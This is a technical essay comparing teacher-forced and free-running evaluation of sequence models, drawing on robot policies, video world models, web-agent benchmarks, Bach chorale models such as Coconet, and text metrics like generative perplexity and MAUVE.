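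Leaving out the history would also prevent copying, but on five of the six robots, policies that saw two frames did better than policies that saw one, despite the copying.

### A robot arm that never starts

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found a similar failure on a real robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 human demonstrations, measured how well they predicted the actions in 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared the results with 930 attempts on the robot.

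The policy with the lowest held-out error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96 percent of them the arm never left its starting position. No held-out demonstration shows this failure, because the human operator always moved eventually.

The demonstrations began with a short idle period before the operator moved, during which the correct prediction was to stay still. Cutting this period from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success rate in matched tests from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. The retrained policies scored slightly worse on their own held-out data, but that data also lacked the idle frames, so the scores before and after retraining weren't directly comparable.

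The error scores of different policies weren't all comparable either. Cowling scored Diffusion Policy on 24 future steps and another policy on 100, and errors grow as policies predict further ahead. The fairest comparison is between SmolVLA and π0.5, which both predicted 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of attempts and π0.5 in 73 percent. Among attempts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71 and 73 percent.

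The held-out error was therefore informative about what the arm did after it started. For SmolVLA, the error's rank correlation with success was −0.81 among attempts in which the arm started, but its correlation with whether the arm started at all was −0.18. Cowling recommends reporting the two outcomes separately, much as a music model's loss can be split into when a note changes and what it changes to.

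More training data also lowered the error and raised the success rate for every policy. But among copies of a policy trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not usefully predict which would do best.

### Copying the last frame of a video

Copying is a natural baseline for video, because the background of a scene often stays still. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average squared error of the pixels. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1,

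PSNR = −10 log₁₀(average squared error)

and higher is better. If 2 percent of pixels change by half the brightness range and the rest stay the same, copying the last frame has an average squared error of 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005, and scores 23 decibels. Yet it gets every moving object wrong.

In 2024, the robotics company 1X designed a public challenge for video models, using recordings from its humanoid robot EVE. Each example had 16 images at two per second, with 256 tokens per image, and the task was to predict the next image. The low frame rate made copying the previous image less useful, and the organisers later removed pauses from the data. The challenge's documentation, reproduced on the Ecosyste.ms page *1xgpt*, defines three ways to score a prediction.

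| Kind of score | What the model sees before it predicts a token |
|---|---|
| Fully teacher-forced | All the true earlier tokens, including those in the same image |
| Temporally teacher-forced | All the true earlier images, and its own tokens within the current one |
| Fully autoregressive | A few true opening images, and its own output after that |

The first prize was for the temporally teacher-forced loss, which follows the same rule as the frame-wise scores for Bach's chorales. 1X offered $10,000 for reaching a loss of 8.0 nats per token. The larger of its own two baseline models had a loss of 8.79, compared with 12.48 for uniform guessing. 1X described a lower loss as better understanding of the data, but the loss alone can't establish that, because the model gets a new true image before every prediction. The leaderboard listed no score for copying the last image.

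In *Generative World Modelling for Humanoids*, Mereu, Scannell and colleagues (2025) describe their winning entry to a later round, in which the model had to predict 17 frames as three blocks of tokens. During training they tracked two validation losses, one computed with the true earlier blocks as input and the other with the model's own predictions, as in the competition. They call the first loss "optimistic" and "unrealistic". It correctly measures the likelihood of the real video, but it was a poor predictor of the score they would get. Scheduled sampling did not meaningfully improve the results.

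A second contest asked for the image two seconds ahead and scored it by PSNR. Copying the current image works less well that far ahead, but PSNR has another trivial solution, which is to blend the possible outcomes. Suppose a robot's arm is equally likely to end up on the left or the right. A model that draws the arm in one place is right half the time and wrong in two places the other half. A model that draws a faint arm in both places has half the expected squared error, although no real image looks like that.

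Mereu and colleagues took advantage of this by averaging 20 predictions, which blurred the fast-moving parts of the image. Their PSNR on validation data rose from 22.6 to 24.9 decibels, but their score on a measure of how realistic the images look, where lower is better, worsened from 40 to 91. They acknowledged the trade-off and wrote that the best way to generate images for a robot's decisions remained an open question.

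A video model is useful for control if it can predict which actions will succeed. 1X planned a third contest to test this, in which a model would rank several robot policies by simulating what each would do. Newer benchmarks take the same approach. *GigaWorld-1* pairs more than 324,000 simulated attempts with real robot runs to study what makes a video model reliable for judging policies. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* also uses a video model to simulate each policy's actions, and identifies errors that build up over long rollouts as a main obstacle. A low loss on the next image is weak evidence that these errors will stay small, since the model must simulate many frames without seeing a true one.

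### Recorded clicks and live websites

Computer-use agents carry out tasks by clicking and typing. *Mind2Web* (2023) tests them on saved copies of web pages from human demonstrations. At each step, the agent sees the page as the human left it and predicts the next action. The evaluator loads the next saved page whether or not the prediction was right.

Step accuracy can therefore make an agent look more capable than it is. If an agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time and errors are independent, it has only a 35 percent chance of getting ten steps in a row right. A live agent might recover from a mistake, but a test on a saved copy can't measure this.

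*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites that scores whether the agent completes the whole task. Most agents scored about 30 percent. In later tests for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the highest score was 42.3 percent, for GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0 percent with one set of browsing tools and 36.7 percent with another. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. With 300 tasks, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

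These percentages are task completion rates, so they can't be compared directly with step accuracy. The live tests also cost more, and live websites can change between runs. The GPT-5 run cost $171 (about $0.57 per task), and the better Claude Sonnet 4 run cost $1,577 (about $5.26 per task).

Recorded tests can also underrate an agent. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that its agent clicks on a text box before typing in it, as many people do, while Mind2Web expects it to type immediately. Suppose a form has five boxes. The agent clicks on the first, and the evaluator marks this wrong, then loads a page with that box already filled in. The same thing happens with the other four boxes, so the agent scores zero out of five on a form it could have completed in ten actions on a live site.

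As a compromise, semi-online tests keep the saved pages but put the agent's own earlier actions and notes in its history, and can stop at the first action that doesn't match the recording. An agent that relied on seeing the human's previous actions would do worse on these tests. They are still easy to run and repeat, but the agent that clicks before typing would fail at the first box.

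## What does free-running evaluation measure, and what does it miss?

Free-running evaluation measures what a model produces from its own earlier outputs, given a particular set of prompts, sampling rule and length. The result also depends on the scoring method. The repeat baseline generates a single note that never changes, which should be easy to recognize as a failure, but one popular automatic measure can score it better than real music.

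### From prompt to verdict

The evaluator first chooses what prompts to use, if any. In *Symbolic Music Generation with Transformer-GANs*, Muhamed, Li and colleagues prompted models of piano music with seven ten-second openings and generated 84 one-minute samples from each model for listeners. For automatic measures, they used no prompt and generated 200 pieces of 4,096 tokens per model. The two set-ups can give different results. For example, the mixture of good music and noise described earlier would continue a prompt well but produce mostly noise without one.

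The evaluator then picks a rollout length and a sampling rule, which turns the model's probabilities into a choice at each step. Rollouts that are too short end before errors can build up.

Comparing a rollout note by note with the rest of the real piece fails to judge it fairly when there is more than one good continuation. If a phrase continues E, F, G, A in half of all pieces and C, B, A, G in the other half, a rollout with one continuation matches no notes in a piece with the other.

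| Model | Notes that match the real piece | Rollouts that are one of the two tunes | Teacher-forced NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one tune at random and plays it | 50% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always plays E, F, G, A | 50% | 100% | Infinite |
| Picks one of the two possible notes at random at each step | 50% | 12.5% | 2.77 |

All three models match the real piece equally often, even though the first is perfect, the second leaves out one of the two tunes, and the third usually plays neither. The evaluator therefore needs another measure to tell them apart.

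### Checking the result

For some tasks, a program can check the outcome, such as whether a path reaches its goal or a car completes its route. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, regardless of how the model gets there. It measures only what the program checks. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores 100 percent, which is fine for arithmetic but not for composing, where outputs should vary.

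Artificial data can allow such a check, though music and prose rarely do. Rollouts of the made-up melody should change pitch about once a second, and each new pitch should be one of five candidates. The repeat baseline fails the first test. The holding model passes it, but only about one in ten of its new pitches would be a candidate. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) also uses data from a known source, a Markov chain, and warns that two popular text measures, generative perplexity and MAUVE, may improve while large errors in the distribution remain.

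### Asking people

For open-ended output, people usually rate samples or choose between them. In a study by Muhamed and colleagues, listeners preferred the new model to Music Transformer by 57 percent to 43. The new model's NLL was also slightly lower, at 1.75 per token against 1.79.

The comparison with the paper's own starting model, a transformer with an NLL of 1.74, is more revealing. After further training against a second network that learned to spot generated music, the NLL rose to 1.75, but listeners' ratings improved. The evidence for that improvement is weaker than it looks, because the reported p-value is 0.031 but the test statistic printed beside it, 3.27 with two degrees of freedom, corresponds to about 0.19.

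In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) asked nine people to compare 35-word openings from twelve text generators and from real text. Two of the generators were rated higher than the real text. The higher-rated one led by 73 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 60 percent of comparisons against real text. Each source appeared in only about 46 comparisons, so the standard error of a win rate is about seven percentage points, and the result is poor evidence that either generator writes better than people. Franca and Tong treat the ratings only as broad tiers.

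A person who sees one sample at a time also can't tell that a model always produces the same one. Franca and Tong show that this applies to any judge, human or machine, that scores samples separately. If s(x) is the judge's score for a sample x, then

average of s(x) over a model's samples ≤ highest possible s(x)

and a model reaches that maximum by producing the judge's favourite sample every time.

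### Asking another model

Much of the recent evidence on automatic judges comes from diffusion language models, which write a whole text at once by removing noise in steps. Their exact likelihood is generally too hard to compute, so researchers have to judge samples. The usual measure is generative perplexity, the perplexity of the generated text under a fixed reference model, often GPT-2 Large. If G is the generator's distribution and R the reference model's, its logarithm, before dividing by length, is

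average of −ln R(x) over samples from G = H(G) + KL(G ‖ R)

H(G) is the entropy of the generator's output. A generator can therefore improve its score either by moving closer to the reference model or by producing less varied output. The teacher-forced NLL has a similar formula, but its entropy term is the entropy of the data, which is the same for every model.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, noticed the same weakness in a model of human judgment. If people rate each sample by how probable it seems to them, the generator with the highest score always produces the sample they find most probable, so the objective needs an added reward for variety.

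Suppose the reference model has the true probabilities for the made-up melody. At ten frames a second, real melodies average 0.486 nats per frame, a generative perplexity of 1.63. The repeat baseline, which holds one note forever, averages only 0.105 nats per frame, a perplexity of 1.11. It scores better than real music even though the reference model is perfect. Evaluation without the true history therefore still rewards trivial continuations if the reference model gives them high probability.

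Franca and Tong demonstrated this on text with a program that lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then starts again. The output had a generative perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real text and far better than the 35.3 of an ordinary language model. It also passed the usual check, which measures the variety of tokens within each sample.

In another test, reported in *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) gradually replaced a set of real texts with copies of a single text. Generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, and the safeguard hardly changed. The measure also gave better scores to the reference model's own text. With GPT-2 Large as the reference, its own text scored 7.5 and text from the larger GPT-2 XL scored 8.5.

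A newer method is to ask a language model which of two texts is better. Franca and Tong tried four such judges on the trained generators and on four programs that write nonsense. Three judges rated all four nonsense programs below every trained generator. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, often called both texts poor and rated a program that picks common tokens at random above the ordinary language model.

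Another judge, Nemotron, had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings. It also tended to give higher ratings to generators with less varied output. Nemotron rates each sample in isolation, so an evaluator has to measure variety separately.

### Comparing whole sets

An evaluator can detect missing variety by comparing a set of samples with a set of real examples. MAUVE does this for text. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, describe the procedure. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an algorithm sorts the real and generated texts into clusters. Let P and Q be the shares of real and generated texts in each cluster. For every λ between 0 and 1, the evaluator mixes them into R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and plots the point

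(exp(−c × KL(P ‖ R)), exp(−c × KL(Q ‖ R)))

MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. The constant c sets the scale of the scores. With c = 5, the default in the standard software, MAUVE is 1 if the shares are identical and about 0.004 if the two sets have no clusters in common. Because MAUVE uses both divergences, a model's score falls if it produces unrealistic text or leaves out kinds of text that people write.

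The repeating list of common tokens scores 0.004, the lowest possible. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) used MAUVE to compare model-written messages with human ones from Reddit and two collections of chatbot conversations. Base models, trained only to predict text, scored 0.95 to 0.97. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, scored substantially lower, so they are worse at imitating users, though not necessarily worse as assistants.

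A high MAUVE score means little if the embedding doesn't capture what is wrong with the text. The standard version uses the language model's internal state at the last token, and Kornhardt and colleagues found that this version didn't detect random tokens near the beginning of the text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) points out that some researchers used embedding models that read only the first 75 to 256 tokens by default. Weaker embedding models also gave the same generated data higher scores than stronger ones did. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that the embedding clusters are sensitive to damaged syntax or coherence but not to several surface-level changes.

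MAUVE is also noisy. In *Lost in Interpolation* (2026), it varied more between random seeds than generative perplexity did, perhaps because of the clustering step. The standard setting is one cluster for every ten samples, and Kornhardt and colleagues found that the score still hadn't stabilized at 5,000 samples. This may be because the number of clusters grows with the number of samples. Pillutla and colleagues prove an error bound for a related score in which one term is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of clusters and n the number of samples, so that term doesn't shrink if k grows in proportion to n.

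Kornhardt and colleagues propose SOL, a distance that uses the internal states at all tokens, without clustering. With the same embedding model, SOL had a rank correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of how human-like the text was, and MAUVE had 0.86. This difference means little with only eight systems to rank. A better argument for SOL is that its estimates are steadier.

For audio, images and video, the usual choice is a Fréchet distance. A network turns each example into numerical features, and the evaluator fits a bell curve to the features of each set. For a single feature with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

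distance = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The full version covers many features and the correlations between them, but ignores everything else about the distributions. If half the real clips have a feature value of −1 and half have +1, a model whose clips form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 gets a distance of zero. Video also needs features computed on whole clips, because a model that froze on a different realistic image each time could still do well on a distance computed from single images.

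Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2026), in *LiveBand*, report Fréchet distances for a system that plays along with live music. Lower is better.

| System | First features, 0–10 s | First features, 10–20 s | Second features, 0–10 s | Second features, 10–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real accompaniment | 1.22 | 1.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| LiveBand | 1.55 | 1.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Older system | 2.81 | 4.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

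Over the first ten seconds, LiveBand was well ahead of the older system on one set of features and level with it on the other. Over the next ten, the older system got much worse on both, so the length of the rollout mattered as much as the choice of features. LiveBand matched or slightly beat the real accompaniments on separate scores for beat alignment and fit with the other instruments, but listeners rated the fit at 4.1 out of 5 for the real accompaniments and 3.4 for LiveBand.

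Set distances don't detect copying either. In Kornhardt and colleagues' main benchmark, a set of real texts had a SOL distance of 2.07 from the reference texts, and the best model's distance was 18.97. A program that printed stored training documents at random should score about as well as the real texts, and readers would find its output natural. An evaluator can detect such a program by searching the training data for matching passages or by computing the NLL on new text.

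### What the sampling rule changes

Most evaluators adjust the model's probabilities before sampling. At temperature T, the evaluator raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the most likely options, and in slow-moving sequences the most likely option is usually to repeat the last frame.

In the made-up melody, the five-candidate model has the true probabilities and should change pitch once a second. This is how often it changes at lower temperatures.

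| Temperature | 2 frames per second | 10 frames per second | 100 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.025 | 0.002 |

At a temperature of 0.5 and ten frames a second, a perfect model holds each note for about 40 seconds. On the finest grid, even a temperature of 0.9 halves how often the note changes. A listener might conclude from these rollouts that the model had learned only to hold notes, when the sampling rule is the cause. The NLL is ordinarily computed at temperature 1, but an evaluator can apply the sampling temperature before computing it. At 0.5 and ten frames a second, this raises the NLL from 0.486 to 0.764 nats per frame.

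Kornhardt and colleagues found that language model samples were closest to real text at temperatures of about 0.9 to 1.0 and got worse above or below that range. The best setting can differ between models. When Muhamed and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens, listeners' ratings rose for their original transformer but fell for the version with extra training. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the setting for each model on separate data.

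MAUVE scores depend on the sampling settings, although *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) argues that nobody can "hack" the metric by tuning them. Pillutla and colleagues compare ways of estimating MAUVE partly by how well they identify good settings. MAUVE is still harder to exploit through tuning than generative perplexity, because it penalises lost variety.

### Scoring the true note after a sampled one

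One compromise is to condition the model on its own samples but still score the true continuation. This needs no outside judge, and the model's own mistakes affect the score. Coconet's frame-wise evaluation, which Huang and colleagues consider more representative, does this within each chord.

The difficulty is that the true note has nothing to do with the sampled one. Let h be the true history, and let x₁ and x₂ be Bach's soprano and alto notes in the next frame. The model samples its own soprano note, z₁, and the evaluator then records −ln Q(x₂ | h, z₁). The model drew z₁ without seeing Bach's frame, so once h is known, z₁ carries no information about x₂:

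P(x₂ | h, z₁) = P(x₂ | h)

Because the log loss is proper, a model gets the best expected score by predicting P(x₂ | h) for the alto, regardless of the soprano note z₁. The same argument applies to the tenor and bass, so the best-scoring model chooses the notes within each chord independently of one another, given the history.

Suppose two coins always land the same way, like the two voices in unison earlier. Half the time, the first outcome sampled from the true model differs from the real one, and the model then gives the real second outcome a probability of zero.

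| Model | Truth after each coin | Truth after each pair, one sample | Truth after each pair, averaged over unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | ln 2 | Infinite | 2 ln 2 |
| Independent coins | 2 ln 2 | 2 ln 2 | 2 ln 2 |

Coconet's evaluation averages the frame's probability over five passes before taking the logarithm. In the coin example, all five samples are wrong with probability 1/32, so the true model's expected loss is still infinite. Even with unlimited passes, the true model would score only as well as a model that treats the coins as independent.

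In a chorale, the model might sample a soprano note that suits A minor where Bach wrote C major. A good model would then harmonise the note it sampled, and the evaluator would penalise it for not matching Bach's alto. Errors do build up within a chord, as Huang and colleagues feared, but this score penalises a good chord that Bach didn't write in the same way. Huang and colleagues trained Coconet on the ordinary likelihood, so the score didn't distort the model, but it could mislead anyone who uses it to choose between models.

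Scheduled sampling turns the same idea into a training loss. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, kept each true token in the history with probability ε and lowered ε during training. Huszár analysed the loss for pairs of symbols with unlimited data. If ε is zero, a model that treats the two symbols as independent gets the lowest loss. If ε is between 0 and 1, the model with the lowest loss lies between that one and the true distribution.

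For the locked coins, the training loss is lowest when the model's coins match with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε is the probability that the model sees the true first coin during training. If it sees the true coin half the time, an ideally trained model produces coins that disagree in a quarter of its samples, although real ones never do. Huszár suggests that in longer sequences, the loss pushes a model towards learning which symbols are common at each position and ignoring what came before.

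Yet scheduled sampling helped in practice. On image captions, it raised BLEU-4, which counts matching phrases of up to four words, from 28.8 to 30.6. Always training on the model's own samples lowered the score to 11.2. That drop fits Huszár's argument, but also Bengio and colleagues' explanation that a model has a hard time learning the task this way. Huszár speculates that the successful runs stopped before reaching the bad optimum. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts the criticism but takes the gains as a sign that teacher-forced training needs fixing or replacing.

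The compromise becomes sound if the target changes with the history, as when an expert tells a learner what to do in the situation the learner has reached, but the targets in a recorded chorale are fixed.

### Cost, noise and small differences

Much of the extra computing time in free-running evaluation goes to generating the samples, and scoring them can be fast by comparison. Kornhardt and colleagues needed 71 seconds on one graphics card to compute GPT-2 Large's internal states, and about one second to calculate the distance using 5,000 samples.

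Noise is often a bigger problem than computing time. A 57–43 preference needs about 200 comparisons to be two standard errors from an even split, and a 52–48 preference needs 2,500. Automatic measures can also be too noisy. Muhamed and colleagues varied the length of the generated passages used in training from 128 to 1,024 tokens and found no statistically significant differences on their automatic measures. Their test of whether the method had reduced exposure bias was also too variable to be conclusive.

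Teacher forcing scores two models on the same tokens, so much of the variation cancels in the difference between their losses. Suppose one model's loss is lower by 0.01 nats per token on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 from token to token. If tokens were independent, the lead would be two standard errors above zero after (2 × 0.3/0.01)² = 3,600 tokens. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real number is higher, but test sets are often far larger than that. Teacher-forced scores are therefore better for comparing successive versions of one model, or two models that differ in a single design choice, even when no listener could hear the difference.

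Teacher-forced scores are also better for rare events. If one piece in a thousand moves to a distant key, 200 rollouts will probably contain no example even if the model is perfect. With the true history, an evaluator can check the probability the model gives to such a move at any point in a real piece. The evaluator must also include pieces without the move to avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

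## Does averaging over prediction orders remove the reward for holding?

Averaging over prediction orders doesn't remove the reward for holding. A model that predicts frames in random order can still copy, because by the time it reaches a frame it has usually seen a neighbouring frame. Averaging over random orders cut one model's loss on Bach's chorales to about a quarter of its value in time order, but part of that drop probably comes from an averaging formula that doesn't produce a valid probability.

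### How one network learns every order

An orderless model can predict any part of a sequence from any other part. *Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimation* (Uria, Côté and colleagues, 2016) describes how to train one. Each training step picks a random set of variables to reveal and sets the rest to zero. The network also receives a list of which variables are hidden, since a zero could otherwise mean "hidden" or "off". It then predicts all the hidden variables at once.

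For a piece with D notes, the training loss is D times the average loss on the hidden notes. Averaged over many random choices of which notes to hide, this equals the total loss for predicting the notes one at a time in a random order. A single pass through the network can therefore estimate a total that would otherwise take D separate predictions.

Coconet learns in this way from excerpts with four voices and 128 frames, or 512 notes. The trained network can score a chorale forwards, backwards or in any other order. Training doesn't force the probabilities from these orders to match, and Uria and colleagues warn that they will generally differ for the same data.

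### The same total, spread differently

If a model's predictions all agreed, they would come from a single joint distribution, and the chain rule would give the same total loss in every order. These are the holding model's average losses, in rounded nats, for three frames of the made-up melody at ten frames a second, with 50 pitches.

| Order of prediction | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
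| Frames 1, 2, 3 | 3.91 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 5.34 |
| Frames 1, 3, 2 | 3.91 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 5.34 |

Predicting frame 3 before frame 2 gives a higher loss on frame 3, because the pitch has had two chances to change. The loss on frame 2 is then low, since it nearly always matches one of its neighbours. The reduction in loss on frame 2 exactly offsets the increase on frame 3.

For a coherent model like this one, averaging over orders can therefore only move loss between steps. The holding model and the five-candidate model have the same total losses as in time order, so the better model's lead still shrinks to 0.023 nats per frame at 100 frames a second.

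Copying also remains easy. In a random order, the middle of three adjacent frames is equally likely to come first, second or last among them, so both its neighbours are visible a third of the time and at least one is visible two thirds of the time. For a long melody, a rule that copies the nearest visible frame would be right two thirds of the time.

| Frames per second | Time order | Random order |
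|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 38% |
| 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% |

Random order makes the rule less accurate, but a finer grid restores most of what it loses.

### Coconet's random-order scores

Huang and colleagues scored Coconet in random order on all three grids, using the same frame-wise procedure as in time order.

| Unit | Quarter-note grid | Eighth-note grid | Sixteenth-note grid |
|---|---|---|---|
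| Nats per frame | 5.03 | 1.84 | 0.57 |
| Nats per quarter note | 5.03 | 3.68 | 2.28 |

On quarter notes, Coconet in random order ties with RNN-NADE at 5.03. On sixteenth notes, it seems far ahead, scoring 0.57 against RNN-NADE's 2.05.

The second row, converted from the published scores, is suspicious. By the chain rule, a coherent model's total can't fall as the grid gets finer. Coconet's total rose from 7.79 to 8.88 nats per quarter note in time order, but fell by more than half in random order.

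A poorly trained quarter-note network could produce a fall like this. But if 2.28 were a true likelihood, the loss for the quarter notes alone could be no higher than 2.28, and Coconet would have cut RNN-NADE's loss there by at least 55 percent.

Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation for the good random-order scores. They averaged over five orders in both tests, but the five time-order passes differ only in the order of the voices. They believe random orders complement one another better. In a forward pass, for example, predictions are uncertain at the start of a piece and more certain towards the end, and in a backward pass the reverse is true.

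### Probabilities that sum to 13.25

Whether different orders can complement one another in this way depends on how the evaluator combines them. The published procedure takes one frame at a time, averages the probability it received in the five passes, and takes the logarithm. It then averages over frames:

loss per frame = −(1/T) × sum over frames t of ln[(p₁(t) + p₂(t) + … + p₅(t))/5]

Here pₘ(t) is the probability of the true chord at frame t in pass m. Adding the logarithms over frames gives the logarithm of the product of the averaged probabilities.

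Huang and colleagues don't show that the result is a probability distribution, and a two-frame example shows that it need not be. Suppose a source picks one of 50 pitches at random and plays it in both frames. Each of the 50 possible sequences has a true probability of 0.02. Whether it predicts forwards or backwards, a perfect model gives the frame it predicts first a probability of 0.02 and the other frame a probability of 1.

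| How the evaluator combines the two orders | Probability of each true sequence | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Average each frame, then multiply | 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26 | 1.35 |
| Multiply within each order, then average | (0.02 + 0.02)/2 = 0.02 | 3.91 |

The first method gives the 50 true sequences a total probability of about 13. It gives 0.0001 to each of the 2,450 sequences with two different pitches, which never occur, so the total is 13.25, but a probability distribution has to sum to 1. The frame-by-frame average includes the forward pass's prediction of the second frame and the backward pass's prediction of the first, and each assigns probability 1 to the correct pitch only because the pass was given the other frame. No model could generate both frames that way, since it has to generate one of them first.

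*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies several ways of averaging models' predictions, all of which rescale the result to sum to 1. Coconet's formula does not do this. In the example, dividing by 13.25 to rescale the result would raise the loss to 3.93 nats, slightly worse than the true value.

The error also gets larger on a finer grid. If the same source holds its pitch for a whole quarter note, the perfect model's true loss is 3.91 nats however many frames the note fills. Averaging frame by frame over all orders gives 3.91 nats for one frame, 1.35 for two and 1.12 for four. Real chorales contain much more than held notes, so we can't use this example to estimate the size of the effect in Coconet's scores. But it shows that the total from this formula can fall as the grid gets finer, even when the model and the music stay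 the same.

With five random passes, a frame in the middle of a piece has at least one visible neighbour in at least one pass 99.6 percent of the time. If a single pass predicts the frame with near certainty, the loss after averaging is at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, however badly the other four do. The formula therefore strengthens the reward for holding instead of removing it.

Coconet's time-order scores don't have this problem. All five passes predict a frame from the same past, so the average of their distributions over that frame's chord still sums to 1.

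Uria and colleagues use the valid method for random orders, which averages the probabilities of whole sequences:

P(x) = (P₁(x) + P₂(x) + … + P_K(x))/K

This also describes a model that can generate by picking one of the K orders at random and sampling every variable in that order. Its loss is at least that of the best single order for the piece, and at most ln K higher. With five orders and 128 frames, the difference is at most 0.013 nats per frame, so valid averaging could not turn mediocre passes into a good score.

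All this applies to the formula as printed. The program that produced the published scores may work differently. Only rerunning it with whole-sequence averages would show how much of the improvement remains.

### Did Coconet simply have more practice?

Coconet may also score better in random order because it was trained on random scatterings of notes. Time-order evaluation uses a kind of context that almost never came up in training, with all the known notes on one side and none on the other. The first half of a 512-note excerpt, for example, is only one of more than 10¹⁵² equally likely sets of 256 notes. The network can generalise, but its training included few contexts this one-sided.

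The note-by-note evaluation by Huang, Vaswani and colleagues supports this explanation. Coconet's loss was 0.436 nats per note (6.98 per quarter note) in time order and at most 0.238 nats per note (3.81 per quarter note) in random order.

The paper describes the second figure as an average of losses over several random orders. Unlike averaging probabilities frame by frame, averaging losses can't make a model look better than it is. Suppose one order gives a piece a probability of 0.04 and another gives it 0.01. The average loss is 3.91 nats, while the valid mixture gives the piece a probability of 0.025, a loss of 3.69 nats. The average loss is an upper limit on the mixture's loss, which is why "at most" appears with the published figure.

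If the evaluation worked as described, a 45 percent drop can't come from invalid averaging. A coherent model would have scored the same in both orders, so Coconet's predictions must have been much better in the contexts it was trained on.

Lack of practice in time order doesn't explain why the random-order total fell on finer grids, or why hiding the true notes within each chord seems to have had opposite effects in the two orders. In time order, hiding them raised the loss from 6.98 to 8.88 nats per quarter note, as expected. In random order, it seems to have lowered the loss from at most 3.81 to 2.28, though the comparison is inexact because 3.81 is only an upper limit and one score is for the validation set and the other for the test set. Averaging probabilities frame by frame would produce this kind of reversal. Both explanations are probably right, with practice accounting for much of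 the gap between the orders and the averaging for a further drop.

Taken at face value, 3.81 is also well below Music Transformer's 5.36 nats per quarter note. One possible reason is that the usual training set has only 229 chorales. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that language models can gain from random-order training when data is scarce, and notes that left-to-right is one of the many orders such a model is trained on. The same might be true for a small set of chorales.

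Peracha reports that TonicNet beat Coconet's random-order limit, with 0.220 nats per note against 0.238. But when its chord labels are included, TonicNet's total is 6.34 nats per quarter note, far above Coconet's 3.81.

### Poor samples from a good score

To generate in random order, a model starts with an empty score, picks an empty position at random, samples a pitch for it, and repeats until the score is full. Huang and colleagues found that Coconet produced poor samples this way. They suspected that it predicted badly when few notes were visible, and that these early mistakes made the later notes worse.

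Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly erases part of a finished score and fills it in again, produced better music. The preferred version erases a large share of the notes at first and fewer as it goes on. Each round draws the erased notes independently of one another, given the notes that remain. Early rounds therefore produce clashes, but later rounds can repair them.

To test their suspicion, they varied the chance that each note stayed visible during a round, filled in the erased notes one at a time, and scored the samples with Coconet's own frame-wise loss.

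| Sampling method | Loss on the samples (nats per frame) |
|---|---|
| Plain random order, nothing kept | 1.09 |
| One at a time, 10 percent kept on average | 0.97 |
| One at a time, 25 percent kept on average | 0.80 |
| One at a time, 50 percent kept on average | 0.74 |
| Independent draws, fewer erased over time | 0.52 |

The loss falls as the model gets more context, which fits their suspicion. A low loss is weak evidence of musical quality, because a model can give a low loss to dull music. The best method's samples even have a lower loss (0.52) than real chorales (0.57), although the samples were shorter, at 32 frames, and the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

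A listening test gave better evidence. Participants heard pairs of 34-second clips and judged which sounded more like Bach. Four clips each came from plain random-order sampling, Gibbs sampling and real chorales. Across 96 ratings, listeners found the Gibbs samples significantly more Bach-like than the random-order ones. They also preferred real Bach to the random-order samples, but the difference between Bach and the Gibbs samples was not significant. With about 32 ratings for each pair of sources, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

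Gibbs sampling also has a problem with held notes. If it erased a single frame from the middle of a long note, the model would nearly always put the same pitch back because of the frames on both sides. In the made-up melody at 100 frames a second, redrawing a frame between two matching neighbours would change the pitch only about once in 480,000 tries. Huang and colleagues therefore erased many notes at once.

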